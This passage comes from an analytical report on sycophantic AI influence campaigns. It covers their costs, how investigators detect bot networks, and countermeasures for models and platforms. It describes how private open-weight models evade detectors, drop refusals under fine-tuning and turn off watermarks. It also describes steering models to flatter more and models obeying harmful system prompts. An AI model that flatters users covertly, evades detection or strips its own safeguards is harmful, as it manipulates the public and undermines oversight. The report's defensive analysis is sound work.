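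A campaign might not find 14 million people even if it could pay them. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that recruited there would soon run out of people.

Instead of buying advertisements, a fake account can look for conversations by replying to people, as the Clemson network did. At 63 cents per thousand views, this would be cheaper than the Meta advertisements if more than about one view in 5,700 led to a conversation. No investigation of a real campaign has published that rate. It is probably the most important missing number for estimating what sycophantic agents cost, because it determines whether they can find their own audience or have to buy advertisements to reach one.

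Even an operator with a regular audience can struggle to get users talking about the intended topic. Velez and colleagues paid thousands of people to use their assistant every week, but after five weeks its covert arguments about basic income had reached only a third of the intended users. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the study.

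Conversation is also where AI saves the most labour. A nine-minute chat would cost between 21 cents and $1.43 in wages at Musser's rates, if the worker handled one person at a time. Good persuaders may cost more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid bonuses averaging about £8 per conversation to the best of the ordinary participants in their contest between AI and human persuaders. These people moved opinions by 7.2 points, and the AI's effect was 5.6 points larger. The bonuses were prizes in an experiment, so a troll farm might have to pay more or less.

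The cost of generating text starts to matter a little when an agent tries to befriend someone. The chatbot in the experiments by Chen and colleagues typically wrote five messages per conversation, so 5 cents per conversation is about a cent per message. A friendship in which the agent writes 100 messages would cost about a dollar, and more if the model has to reread a long history each time. Ten seconds of human review per message would add $1.52 per friendship. A thousand such friendships would cost about $2,500, roughly the same as the whole Clemson network, and here a cheap private model would noticeably lower the total. An operator could save still more by dropping human review, but would then have to trust the agent not to say something that gives it away.

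Accounts also become more valuable. When a platform bans an agent with 50 friends, the operator loses months of conversation, compared with 26 cents' worth of work for a spam account. Moving those friends to WhatsApp or Telegram might protect the relationships, but verification codes for these apps cost about ten times as much as codes for X. The operator may also need local phone numbers, because a Russian number would look suspicious for an agent posing as a neighbour from Ohio.

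### If changing minds became cheap

So far AI has made it much cheaper to produce messages than to persuade people. Kunievsky (2025) used an economic model in *Polarization by Design* to study what political elites would do if persuasion became cheap. In the model, a ruling elite needs a majority for one of two policies and can pay to change how many people support each. Small shifts in opinion cost little, but the cost rises disproportionately as the shifts get larger. The elite doesn't know which policy it will want in the future.

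This uncertainty gives the elite a reason to keep the public divided. If 90 percent of people support today's policy, reversing it later means winning over another 40 percent of the population, whereas if the public is evenly split, persuading a few people is enough. Kunievsky proves that whenever a single elite pays to change opinion, it moves the public towards an even split, and does so faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

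A rival complicates matters, because an evenly split public is just as easy for the rival to tip. The elite in power may prefer a majority so large that its rival won't pay to overturn it. Suppose that getting one's preferred policy is worth H, and that shifting a share x of the public costs k × x². In a game with two rounds, the rival will shift opinion by at most

Δ = √(H ÷ k)

A majority larger than ½ + Δ is therefore safe. If H is 1 and k, the cost of persuasion, is 10, Δ is about 0.32 and the elite needs roughly 82 percent support to be safe. If k falls to 4, it needs unanimous support, and below 4 no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest, rivals may preserve broad agreement when persuasion is expensive, but both return to an even split when it is very cheap.

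In the model, a government or party has a motive for dividing its own public that has nothing to do with hatred. But the model measures polarization only by how close the public is to a 50–50 split. That measure would rate a country as highly polarized if it were evenly divided over a tax that nobody feels strongly about, and would not capture the contempt that a nearly unanimous public can have for the few who disagree. A foreign operator who wants a rival country to quarrel has a simpler motive than the elites in the model, who have to govern the people they divide. The prediction also depends on k, the cost of changing minds, which AI will not lower much if most of that cost lies in getting people to listen.

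## How such campaigns are detected

When a campaign runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer cannot see it being used, but the accounts that post its text are still visible. Investigators rely on eight main signals, and running the model privately affects some of them much more than others.

| Signal | Who can see it | Effect of a private open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The AI company | Lost |
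| Copied text | Anyone reading the posts | Mostly lost, as with any language model |
| Machine-written style | Anyone reading the posts | Weaker, especially in short posts |
| Prompt leaks | Anyone reading the posts | Fewer refusals, but other slips remain |
| Account-creation dates | Anyone, on X | None |
| Posting rhythm | Anyone, on public posts | Little |
| Shared infrastructure | Mostly the platform | None |
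| Coordination across accounts | Anyone with enough data | Weaker |

The loss of the logs matters most because they contain the operator's instructions.

Copied text used to be the easiest sign to find, since many campaigns posted the same words from dozens of accounts. Any language model, hosted or private, can vary the wording. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that kept calling the White House press secretary "honest" and "transparent" in slightly different sentences. Alethea's software caught some of the coordination, but the varied wording made the rest of the network harder to find.

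In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on campaigns they had planted themselves, so they knew which channels were fake. They used an open-weight model to write the campaigns for invented channels, then hid these among real posts from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fake channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A search for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but when each channel had its own wording, the AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53.

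### Telling machine text from human text

Software has become very good at recognising long AI-written texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial detector Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 percent of them. Out of 9,687 documents written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. But the documents in this test averaged 751 words, and a reply on X is often a sentence or two.

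Several studies have tested shorter texts. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated tweets on divisive subjects such as abortion and Brexit, using standard models and versions they had fine-tuned (trained further) on real tweets. They then tested detectors and 250 people on these tweets. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models reply to real social media posts and trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people judged posts that an AI had edited. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used dialogues, which give the judge more evidence.

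| Study | Text | Judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins and colleagues | Tweets, standard GPT-4o | People | 61.2% |
| | | GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% |
| | Tweets, fine-tuned GPT-4o | People | 53.9% |
| | | GPTZero | About 50% |
| Pagan and colleagues | Replies by open-weight models | Trained classifier | At least 85% |
| | The same, adjusted to sound more human | Trained classifier | 70–80% |
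| *Perceived Trust and Transparency* | AI-altered LinkedIn posts | People | 43.0% |
| | Human LinkedIn posts | People | 67.3% |
| *Inverse Turing Bench* | Dialogues | People | 54.6% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% |
| | | GPTZero | 89.4% |

People do little better than guessing. Participants recognised 43 percent of the altered LinkedIn posts as AI, which is below half because they could also answer "don't know". They called the altered posts human about as often as they called them AI. Posts altered by a small free model were no easier to spot than those altered by a commercial one. Participants recognised 37.2 percent of the posts altered by Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model, and 48.9 percent of those altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

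Detection software works well on text from models in their standard form but poorly on text from private variants. In tests by Dawkins and colleagues, no off-the-shelf detector got more than 61 percent right on tweets from fine-tuned models. Open weights help an operator most in evading detection, because the developers of detectors may never see a sample of a privately altered model's writing. The classifier that Pagan and colleagues built was trained on replies from the same models it was judging, an advantage that a platform would usually lack. Both studies used models and detectors from 2025 or earlier. Detectors have improved since then, but the excellent results from 2026 are for much longer texts.

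Style is also a poor guide to which model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2, the best performer in the tests by Desai and colleagues, named the right developer for nearly every text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. For eight other developers, including the main Chinese makers of open-weight models, it was right 35 percent of the time. It attributed almost all texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, so an investigator who relied on it would ask Anthropic for logs that don't exist.

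Even a perfect classifier would only show that AI wrote a post. Many people use AI to tidy up the wording of their own opinions, and Dawkins and colleagues point out that it helps people writing in a second language.

### Leaks and the fox8 botnet

In mid-2023 researchers at Indiana University found more than a thousand Twitter accounts that were using ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. They called the network fox8, after one of the fake news sites it promoted. Menczer explains in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that the team found it because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals, which referred to OpenAI's content policy. Neither Botometer, the team's own bot detector, nor software for recognising AI text could tell these accounts from real people. The bots talked with one another and with real users, which led the platform's algorithm to show their posts more widely.

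Menczer believes fox8 was "only the tip of the iceberg", partly because open models without safeguards would not produce such refusals. He is right about refusals, but the Clemson network's uncensored model leaked pieces of its instructions, which revealed more than a refusal would have. Leaks are excellent evidence, but they depend on carelessness, so their absence is weak evidence that a network is genuine.

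### A network of 1,360 accounts

The network that Alethea found turned out to be larger than 400 accounts. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports that Bot Blocker, a research collective, counted more than 1,360. They praised the administration and attacked its critics. The case shows how much investigators can learn without knowing which model an operator uses:

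- **Creation dates.** About 80 percent of the accounts dated from September or October 2024. Alethea found many that shared the same creation date, with no big news event to explain a rush of new users.
- **Speed.** A quarter of the posts appeared at a rate of more than 200 words a minute, faster than a person can type. There were always at least ten seconds between posts.
- **Working hours.** Most activity fell between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time, and there was very little at weekends.
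- **Reused material.** Some accounts had the same profile picture, and many of the pictures came from real people's accounts.

Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but the combination is hard to explain innocently. Someone who pastes prepared text can also exceed 200 words a minute, so the speed shows that nobody typed the posts on the spot, but not that AI wrote them.

Alethea also found an error message that Gemini 2.5 Flash could reproduce word for word. This suggests that at least some of the text came from a hosted model, though the evidence is one message from one account. Nobody has published evidence of who was responsible. Alethea later noted that researchers suspected some human oversight. The Insider reports 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views in total. If the network posted those replies, they averaged about 38 views each, about the same as the Clemson network's.

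*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compares a classifier trained on features such as account age and follower counts with one trained on text. On 2,432 old Twitter accounts, the account-history classifier had an AUC of 0.977 and the text classifier 0.830. Rewriting the bots' posts made the text classifier worse but didn't affect the account-history classifier, which doesn't use the posts. The sample made the task easy, however, because about 46 percent of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1 percent of the bots, at a time when few ordinary users had one. As Katyal acknowledges, stolen accounts, like those in the second Green Cicada network, are harder to detect, and the clue in such cases is a sudden change in behaviour.

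Posting times can also link accounts to each other. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, explains that if several accounts comment on the same post independently, the gaps between their comments should look random, whereas a shared script tends to produce gaps of similar length. In the Telegram test, a detector of this general kind scored at least 0.95 when the fake channels posted within five minutes of one another, but did no better than guessing when they posted further apart.

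Shared infrastructure is mostly visible to the platform, which knows where accounts log in from and which phone numbers they used. Outsiders see part of it. X now shows the country or region an account is linked to, though this label isn't always precise. The Insider reports that Bot Blocker found five groups of supposedly American "MAGA" accounts run from Southeast Asia, the largest with more than 200 members.

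### Looking for a shared message

If the wording differs between posts, a detector can compare their meanings. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly post similar messages at about the same time. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that this worked extremely well against campaigns that posted often. When each fake channel posted the campaign's message four times a day, the AUC was 1.00, even if half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

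Quiet campaigns, with one vaguely worded campaign post per channel per day, were harder to detect. The AUC was still 0.94 or 0.87, depending on the writing style, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake, because some real channels resembled one another even more closely than the fake ones did.

The detector also wrongly flagged some groups more than others. To catch 80 percent of the channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag 16.6 percent of the genuine channels, including 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, 2 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were tiny, so the exact rates are unreliable. But the problem is general, because outlets that relay the same sources look coordinated whether or not anyone is directing them.

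Detection may get harder as more ordinary text comes from AI. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones, all written by one model, the background became about 40 times more alike in meaning and every detector failed. Real platforms are nowhere near that uniform, but the result shows that these detectors depend on variety in the background text. In the same simulation, some channels picked up and repeated the campaign's message, and the detector then flagged several of them as part of the campaign. People won over by a real campaign might also be flagged.

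### Why agreement is a hard case

Suppose an account replies to an angry post about immigration with "You're right, and nobody in charge wants to hear it." A fact-checker has nothing to check, and the reply breaks no content rules because it contains no threat or slur. The person who receives it is probably pleased and has no reason to report it.

Dawkins and colleagues also note that astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, deceives people about who is speaking. The opinion in an astroturfed post need not be false, so tools that look for disinformation miss it. Complaints from users are unlikely to catch what these tools miss. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, the researchers reported that nobody suggested AI had written their comments, even though most of the comments disagreed with people. An agreeable account gives its targets even less reason to be suspicious.

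Affirming replies also pose problems for the automated methods. They are often short, which gives a classifier little text to analyze. Toxicity was one of the features that best separated AI replies from human ones in the tests by Pagan and colleagues, but it may be less useful for replies that are meant to be kind. Detectors that compare meanings look for a common message, but what an affirming account says depends on whom it is answering, so two accounts under one operator might support opposite sides of a dispute. The Telegram test does not show how a detector would handle agents that simply agree, because every campaign in it pushed a fixed claim.

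Defenders have some advantages. A campaign that affirms only one camp, and always with the same contempt for the other, is still repeating a message. An agent that befriends someone also has to write a lot, and the results for dialogues suggest that software can extract more information from a conversation than from one line. But the software needs access to the conversation, and much of a friendship may take place in private messages.

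### Can a persona be too consistent?

Olejnik suggests that the steadiness of an AI persona could give it away. In the experiment with eight personas, the models kept to their assigned politics across 180 unrelated discussions with little variation. The measure was

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

applied to a score for how closely each reply followed the persona's ideology. The median was about 0.058, so replies typically strayed from a persona's average score by around 6 percent. Olejnik recommends that investigators track whether a suspicious account's opinions and rhetoric stay unusually stable in different settings. They could also check its life story across threads, or return to a question in different words.

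No study covered here has directly tested this proposal. Olejnik did not measure any human accounts, so we cannot know whether 0.058 is unusually low, and a committed activist might be just as predictable.

It may also fail to catch a sycophantic agent. The empathetic far-right persona, the closest of the eight to a friendly extremist, was the least consistent, with a coefficient of 0.228. Fu and colleagues found that models playing a character still shift towards the politics of the person they are talking to, so a flattering agent could easily be less consistent than a real partisan.

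The pro-Trump network looked artificial because its posts were inconsistent. Alethea found an account that praised the television host Rachel Maddow in one post and attacked her in another. When the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not release a list of Jeffrey Epstein's clients, some accounts defended the decision and others turned on Trump. Alethea thinks the models were echoing what people were saying online.

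*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how such campaigns could be detected. It turns each account's history into a string of symbols for its actions (such as posting or replying) and its content (such as links or hashtags). It then cuts the string into short segments and measures how much each one differs from everything before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human accounts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3, while some groups of bots changed far less and others far more. The 1,140 fox8 bots in the study varied their content more than people did, contrary to the simple rule that bots are more consistent.

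Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, so a pattern shared by many accounts may be a better clue than how steady any one account is. But the study tracked the kinds of things accounts posted, not their politics or personality, so it doesn't settle whether Olejnik's idea is right.

### Why a good detector is often wrong

Because covert accounts are rare, even an accurate detector is unreliable. If 1 percent of a platform's million accounts were covert, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the genuine accounts would flag 9,000 covert accounts and 19,800 genuine ones.

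- Covert accounts flagged: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000
- Genuine accounts flagged: 2% of 990,000 = 19,800
- Share of flagged accounts that are covert: 9,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 31%

Fewer than a third of the flagged accounts are covert, and the rest belong to innocent people. If only 0.1 percent of all accounts were covert, the covert share of flagged accounts would fall to about 4 percent. With 1 percent covert and the error rates from the hardest Telegram campaign, it would be about 5 percent.

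A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Running the 28,800 flagged accounts through another detector with the same error rates would leave 8,100 covert accounts and 396 genuine ones, so about 95 percent of the final list would be right. The two checks together would miss 1,900 covert accounts. Real signals are seldom independent, though. A retired activist who posts the same opinions all day from a new account could trigger several signals at once.

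Published accuracy figures may overstate how well detectors work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that test sets make detection too easy by picking genuine users at random. It recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, and testing detectors on events later than those they were trained on. Testing on later events matters because bots change. According to *TRACE-Bot* (2026), bots that run on language models have already notably reduced the performance of leading detectors.

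### What outsiders can still see

The Indiana team found fox8 while academics still had free access to Twitter's data. Twitter later ended that access. Menczer writes that researchers have lost the data needed to detect and monitor this kind of manipulation, and that the US government has cut its own programmes against such campaigns and funding for research on them.

These effects are visible in the research. Dawkins and colleagues had to use human tweets collected before the paywall, and Ariyarathne and colleagues used data from before Twitter became X. Much of what researchers know about telling bots from people on the platform comes from a period when few bots used language models and nobody could buy a verified badge.

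Public pages still show details such as when an account joined, what and when it posts, and which pictures it uses. This information was enough for Alethea and Bot Blocker to expose a large network. Telegram allows more access to its data, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected more than a million messages from its public channels through the official interface.

Researchers need bulk data on ordinary accounts to measure how often a detector wrongly flags them. They also need bulk data to look for what Menczer considers the most promising remaining signs of a swarm, which are patterns in timing, in how accounts move through a network and in how their stories develop. Browsing public pages cannot replace bulk data for either purpose, and neither source gives access to private conversations. Unless a platform looks into those conversations, outsiders will learn what a friendly agent has been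 saying only if one of its targets becomes suspicious and shares the messages.

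## Countermeasures aimed at models and their developers

Detection starts only once an agent is posting. Developers could in principle act sooner by changing how their models behave or who can obtain them. The usefulness of each measure depends on whether it still affects an operator who has downloaded an open-weight model, altered it and run it on a private machine.

### Training models to agree less

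If a developer's reward model favours agreement, the most direct remedy is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on answers that endorse a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest one that stops RLHF from making such answers more common. For a single question, it works out as

penalty = ln(W₁ ÷ W₀) ÷ β

where W₁ and W₀ are the average values of e^(β × reward) for agreeing and correcting answers. If W₁ is 1.5 times W₀ and β is 1, the penalty is about 0.41. This keeps RLHF from making a model more sycophantic, but it does nothing about the agreement the model had already learned, which Yang and colleagues found to be most of it. Someone also has to decide which beliefs are false, so the method suits arithmetic better than immigration policy.

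Preference training may contribute more to sycophancy than Yang and colleagues suggest. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, which Yang and colleagues also tested, abandoned correct answers under pressure 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points, from 60.5 to 63.8 percent, but their simulated user argued harder, with four escalating rebuttals. Because the model already gave in most of the time before preference training, there was less room for an increase.

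Blank and colleagues identified a cause of OLMo's sycophancy that is hard to remove from the training data. For about half of OLMo's preference data, a large model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo learned the difference from examples that looked harmless. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly helped. Developers therefore need to be careful about which models write their training data, because inspecting individual examples won't reveal the problem.

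Personal advice often has no correct answer to train on, so Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, had the model consider the other people involved. Given a user's account of a conflict, the model lists the people it affects, writes several replies and judges which replies each person, including the user, would reject. Training then favours the replies that nobody rejects. In conflicts where a Reddit forum had blamed the user, the share of cases in which the models sided with the user fell from 75 to 34.1 percent. When given both sides' accounts of the same conflict, the models cleared both people in 26.6 percent of cases, down from 62.9 percent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a similar idea for politics, that a good answer to a contested question is one opposing groups approve of, but their tests concerned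 personal conduct.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the training reward into parts. The model earns some of it for giving the same answer with and without pressure from the user, and some for changing its answer when the evidence changes. On an outside test with kinds of pressure not used in training, this reward cut one form of sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points.

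Sycophancy has also fallen in at least one commercial product. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations about personal decisions, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. The company trained its next models on invented relationship dilemmas in which the user pushes back, and Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from this training, because much else changed between the two models. Training may not be enough for chatbots that remember their users, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points to separate safeguards for memory.

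### Model size and the mechanism of agreement

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open-weight models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on factual questions. They treat giving in as a threshold:

the model gives in if push > margin

The margin is how strongly the model favours the right answer without social pressure, and the push is how far that pressure moves it towards a wrong one. A user who claimed to be very sure of the wrong answer changed the model's choice in 47 percent of trials, and a supposed expert did so in 55 percent.

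Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, made the model more robust in 17 of 23 comparisons. Of the six models that became less robust, five had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Tuning helped by making models more confident in the true answer, but relative to that confidence, pressure shifted them no less than before. This is a weak defence on political questions such as whether to admit more immigrants, which have no right answer for the model to be confident in. A large, well-tuned model might correct a user's crime statistics and still endorse the user's opinion.

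Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined the internals of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. In a Llama model, the user's opinion began to influence the answer at around layer 12, and it had biased the search towards the wrong option by the time the model retrieved the answer at layer 17. Switching off a small set of heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy. A bare "Are you sure?" affected the model through largely different heads, so one repair would not fix both problems.

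### The same controls in an operator's hands

Anyone who can find and weaken the source of a model's agreement can also strengthen it. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement in each of three models, then subtracted or added it while the models answered 20 users with misguided beliefs. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo on pairs of answers from the large and small models, once with the large model's answers labeled as preferred and once with the small model's.

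| Model and method | Turned down | Starting point | Turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, internal steering (score out of 100) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| Tülu 3, internal steering | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |
| OLMo 3, internal steering | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| OLMo 3, preference data (correct answers abandoned) | 0.6% | 12% | 35% |

Steering barely increased OLMo's sycophancy, but retraining the model did. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) also found that steering could raise or lower sycophancy in finished chatbots, though it often failed in base models.

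An operator would rarely need such methods, because written instructions can do much the same. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), internal steering reduced sycophancy only as much as the best written instruction did. Rathje and colleagues used only instructions to make GPT-4o validate people's politics. The choice of persona matters too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites a correlation of up to 0.87 between how agreeable a persona is and how sycophantic the model becomes.

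A model can also become less sycophantic towards users and more obedient to whoever writes its system prompt, the standing instructions a customer gives it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as markedly less sycophantic but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that the model more often follows system prompts that ask it to state falsehoods when it judges the harm to be low. Training a model to resist pressure might help a campaign's operator, because the personas would concede fewer points to opponents.

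Training against sycophancy protects people who use an ordinary chatbot with default settings, but it does almost nothing for someone whose online friend is a model instructed to flatter them.

### Refusals and bans

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) described tests in which simulated users tried to build an influence operation step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. An operator who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Bans make refusals more effective by limiting the number of attempts.

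Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on. With safeguards off, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic thought even these would need substantial human direction. Mythos 5.1, also tested without safeguards, later scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called that result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated.

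How much a refusal or ban hinders a campaign depends on what the operator does next. The plan against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and the Clemson network switched from OpenAI to Dolphin for unknown reasons. Other operators seem to stay with hosted models. OpenAI linked A2Z, a group it had already disrupted, to an operation later found on Claude. OpenAI also notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. These cases show that operators can switch models, but not how many give up or how much time the rest lose.

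A ban can destroy relationships that a patient operator built over months, but neither a refusal nor a ban at a hosted service affects someone who already runs a model privately. When operators move from hosted services to private models, defenders also lose the usage logs, so fewer takedown reports could mean that operators are working where defenders can't see them, not that they have stopped.

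### Safeguards built into open weights

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot stop misuse by closing an account, so any protection has to be part of the model. Ordinary refusals can weaken when a model is trained further, even on harmless material. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on seven chat models. Training on one set of general instructions weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. An operator who only wanted to adjust a model's tone might remove its refusals by accident. Researchers have designed safeguards to survive retraining, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that these can fail too.

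Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on data filtered to remove knowledge relevant to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining designed to undo the protection. But flattery requires no specialist knowledge that developers could filter out. Sympathy, agreement and political argument are part of ordinary conversation, and a model trained without them would be a poor chatbot. Making refusals permanent would also be of limited use, because the standard models that Olejnik tested argued politics in character without refusing.

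### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. In a well-known design from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the software secretly marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before choosing each word, and nudges the model towards green words. A detector then checks whether a text has more of them than chance would produce:

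z = (green words − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text with 150 green words has a z of about 7, which would almost never happen by chance. A 32-word reply with 24 green words has the same proportion but a z of only 2.8. Roughly 3,500 in every million human replies would contain that many green words by chance and cause false alarms.

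A private operator can simply turn off the watermark, because the operator controls the software that chooses the words and adds it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained models to produce the watermark without special software, but further training on ordinary text removed it. Watermarks could still help platforms recognise text from hosted models, but labelling laws that relied on them would miss text from privately run models.

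### Restricting or staging releases

Developers can also withhold a model's weights or release them in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, holding back the largest version for nine months, partly because it feared that people would use the model to impersonate others and automate fake social media posts. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers should assess the risks before releasing a model, because they cannot take it back, and that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly.

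Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reply that the relevant risk is what an open model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. They also stress that open models support research and spread power more widely. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024) concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Openness has helped research on sycophancy, since Yang and colleagues could trace it through training only because some developers had published intermediate versions of their models and most of the training data as well as the final weights.

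For polarization campaigns, the opponents of restricting open-weight models currently have the better argument. Regulators cannot recall models that operators have already downloaded. The laboratory tests suggest that small models are good enough for much of the work. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and American or European rules might not bind them.

Restriction makes more sense for abilities that open models don't yet have. If running a whole campaign without supervision still requires a model as strong as Mythos Preview, delaying the release of an open equivalent would give platforms time to prepare. That time may be short, because operators are already running crude agent campaigns on open Chinese models.

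### Sharing information between companies

Companies exchange information about influence operations through private tips and public reports. Exchanges between Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic helped expose the No Bell, Kenyan and Burke Institute operations, but the published reports do not measure how much influence this prevented.

Unlike the other measures, sharing can sometimes work against an operator who uses a private model, because a platform can remove accounts whichever model writes for them. But someone first has to find a lead, such as the status report that exposed the Takaichi campaign. If a network runs entirely on a private copy of Dolphin and its staff never paste anything into a hosted chatbot, AI companies have nothing to share.

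## Countermeasures aimed at accounts, platforms and audiences

AI companies cannot stop an operator who runs a private copy of Dolphin, but the operator still needs accounts, a platform that leaves them up and people who will reply. Measures aimed at these needs work the same way whichever model writes the messages. They also affect everyone else on the platform, so a measure that costs an operator a few hundred dollars may not be worth adopting if it shuts out many honest users.

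### Making accounts dearer

Platforms text a code to new users, assuming that phone numbers are scarce. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of websites that lend out disposable numbers, found that people mostly use these sites to get around such checks. The number of messages the sites received for creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year to millions since 2018.

One number can also verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out how much this saves an operator. If a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account has further costs c that it cannot share, then the price of g accounts is

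cost = K × (g ÷ m, rounded up) + c × g

Suppose a phone number costs $1 and supports four accounts, and each account has another 10 cents of costs. A thousand accounts then cost $350, not the $1,100 a platform might expect if it assumed one number per account. If the price of a number doubles, the operator pays 25 cents more per account, while an honest user with one account pays a dollar more. At the original price, limiting each number to one account raises the operator's bill to $1,100 and costs the honest user nothing, though it shuts out families who share a phone. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on one number per account overstate an operator's real costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

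A platform can impose such a limit only on its own service. According to the University of Cambridge, vendors use a single SIM card for hundreds of platforms, recover its cost from the popular ones and treat the rest as profit. Governments can regulate SIM cards directly. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and a Russian law against registering accounts for other people led vendors to suspend sales of Russian verifications by that September, though they kept selling verifications from other countries. Requiring photo ID for SIM cards creates a record of who owns each number, which is dangerous for dissidents.

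Even a steep rise in account prices would matter only to operators with very little money. If each of the 686 accounts in the Clemson network had cost $4.93, the Japanese average, the network's estimated cost, excluding set-up, would have risen from $2,465 to about $5,700.

Operators would pay more under a monthly fee, about $5,500 a month for the same accounts at $8 each. At a dollar a year, the symbolic fee that Schroeder and colleagues suggest would add only $686 annually. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object in *Personhood credentials* that fees fall hardest on people with low incomes and do not stop the most profitable abuse. A fee can even help an impostor if it buys a verification badge. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X sold its blue tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were.

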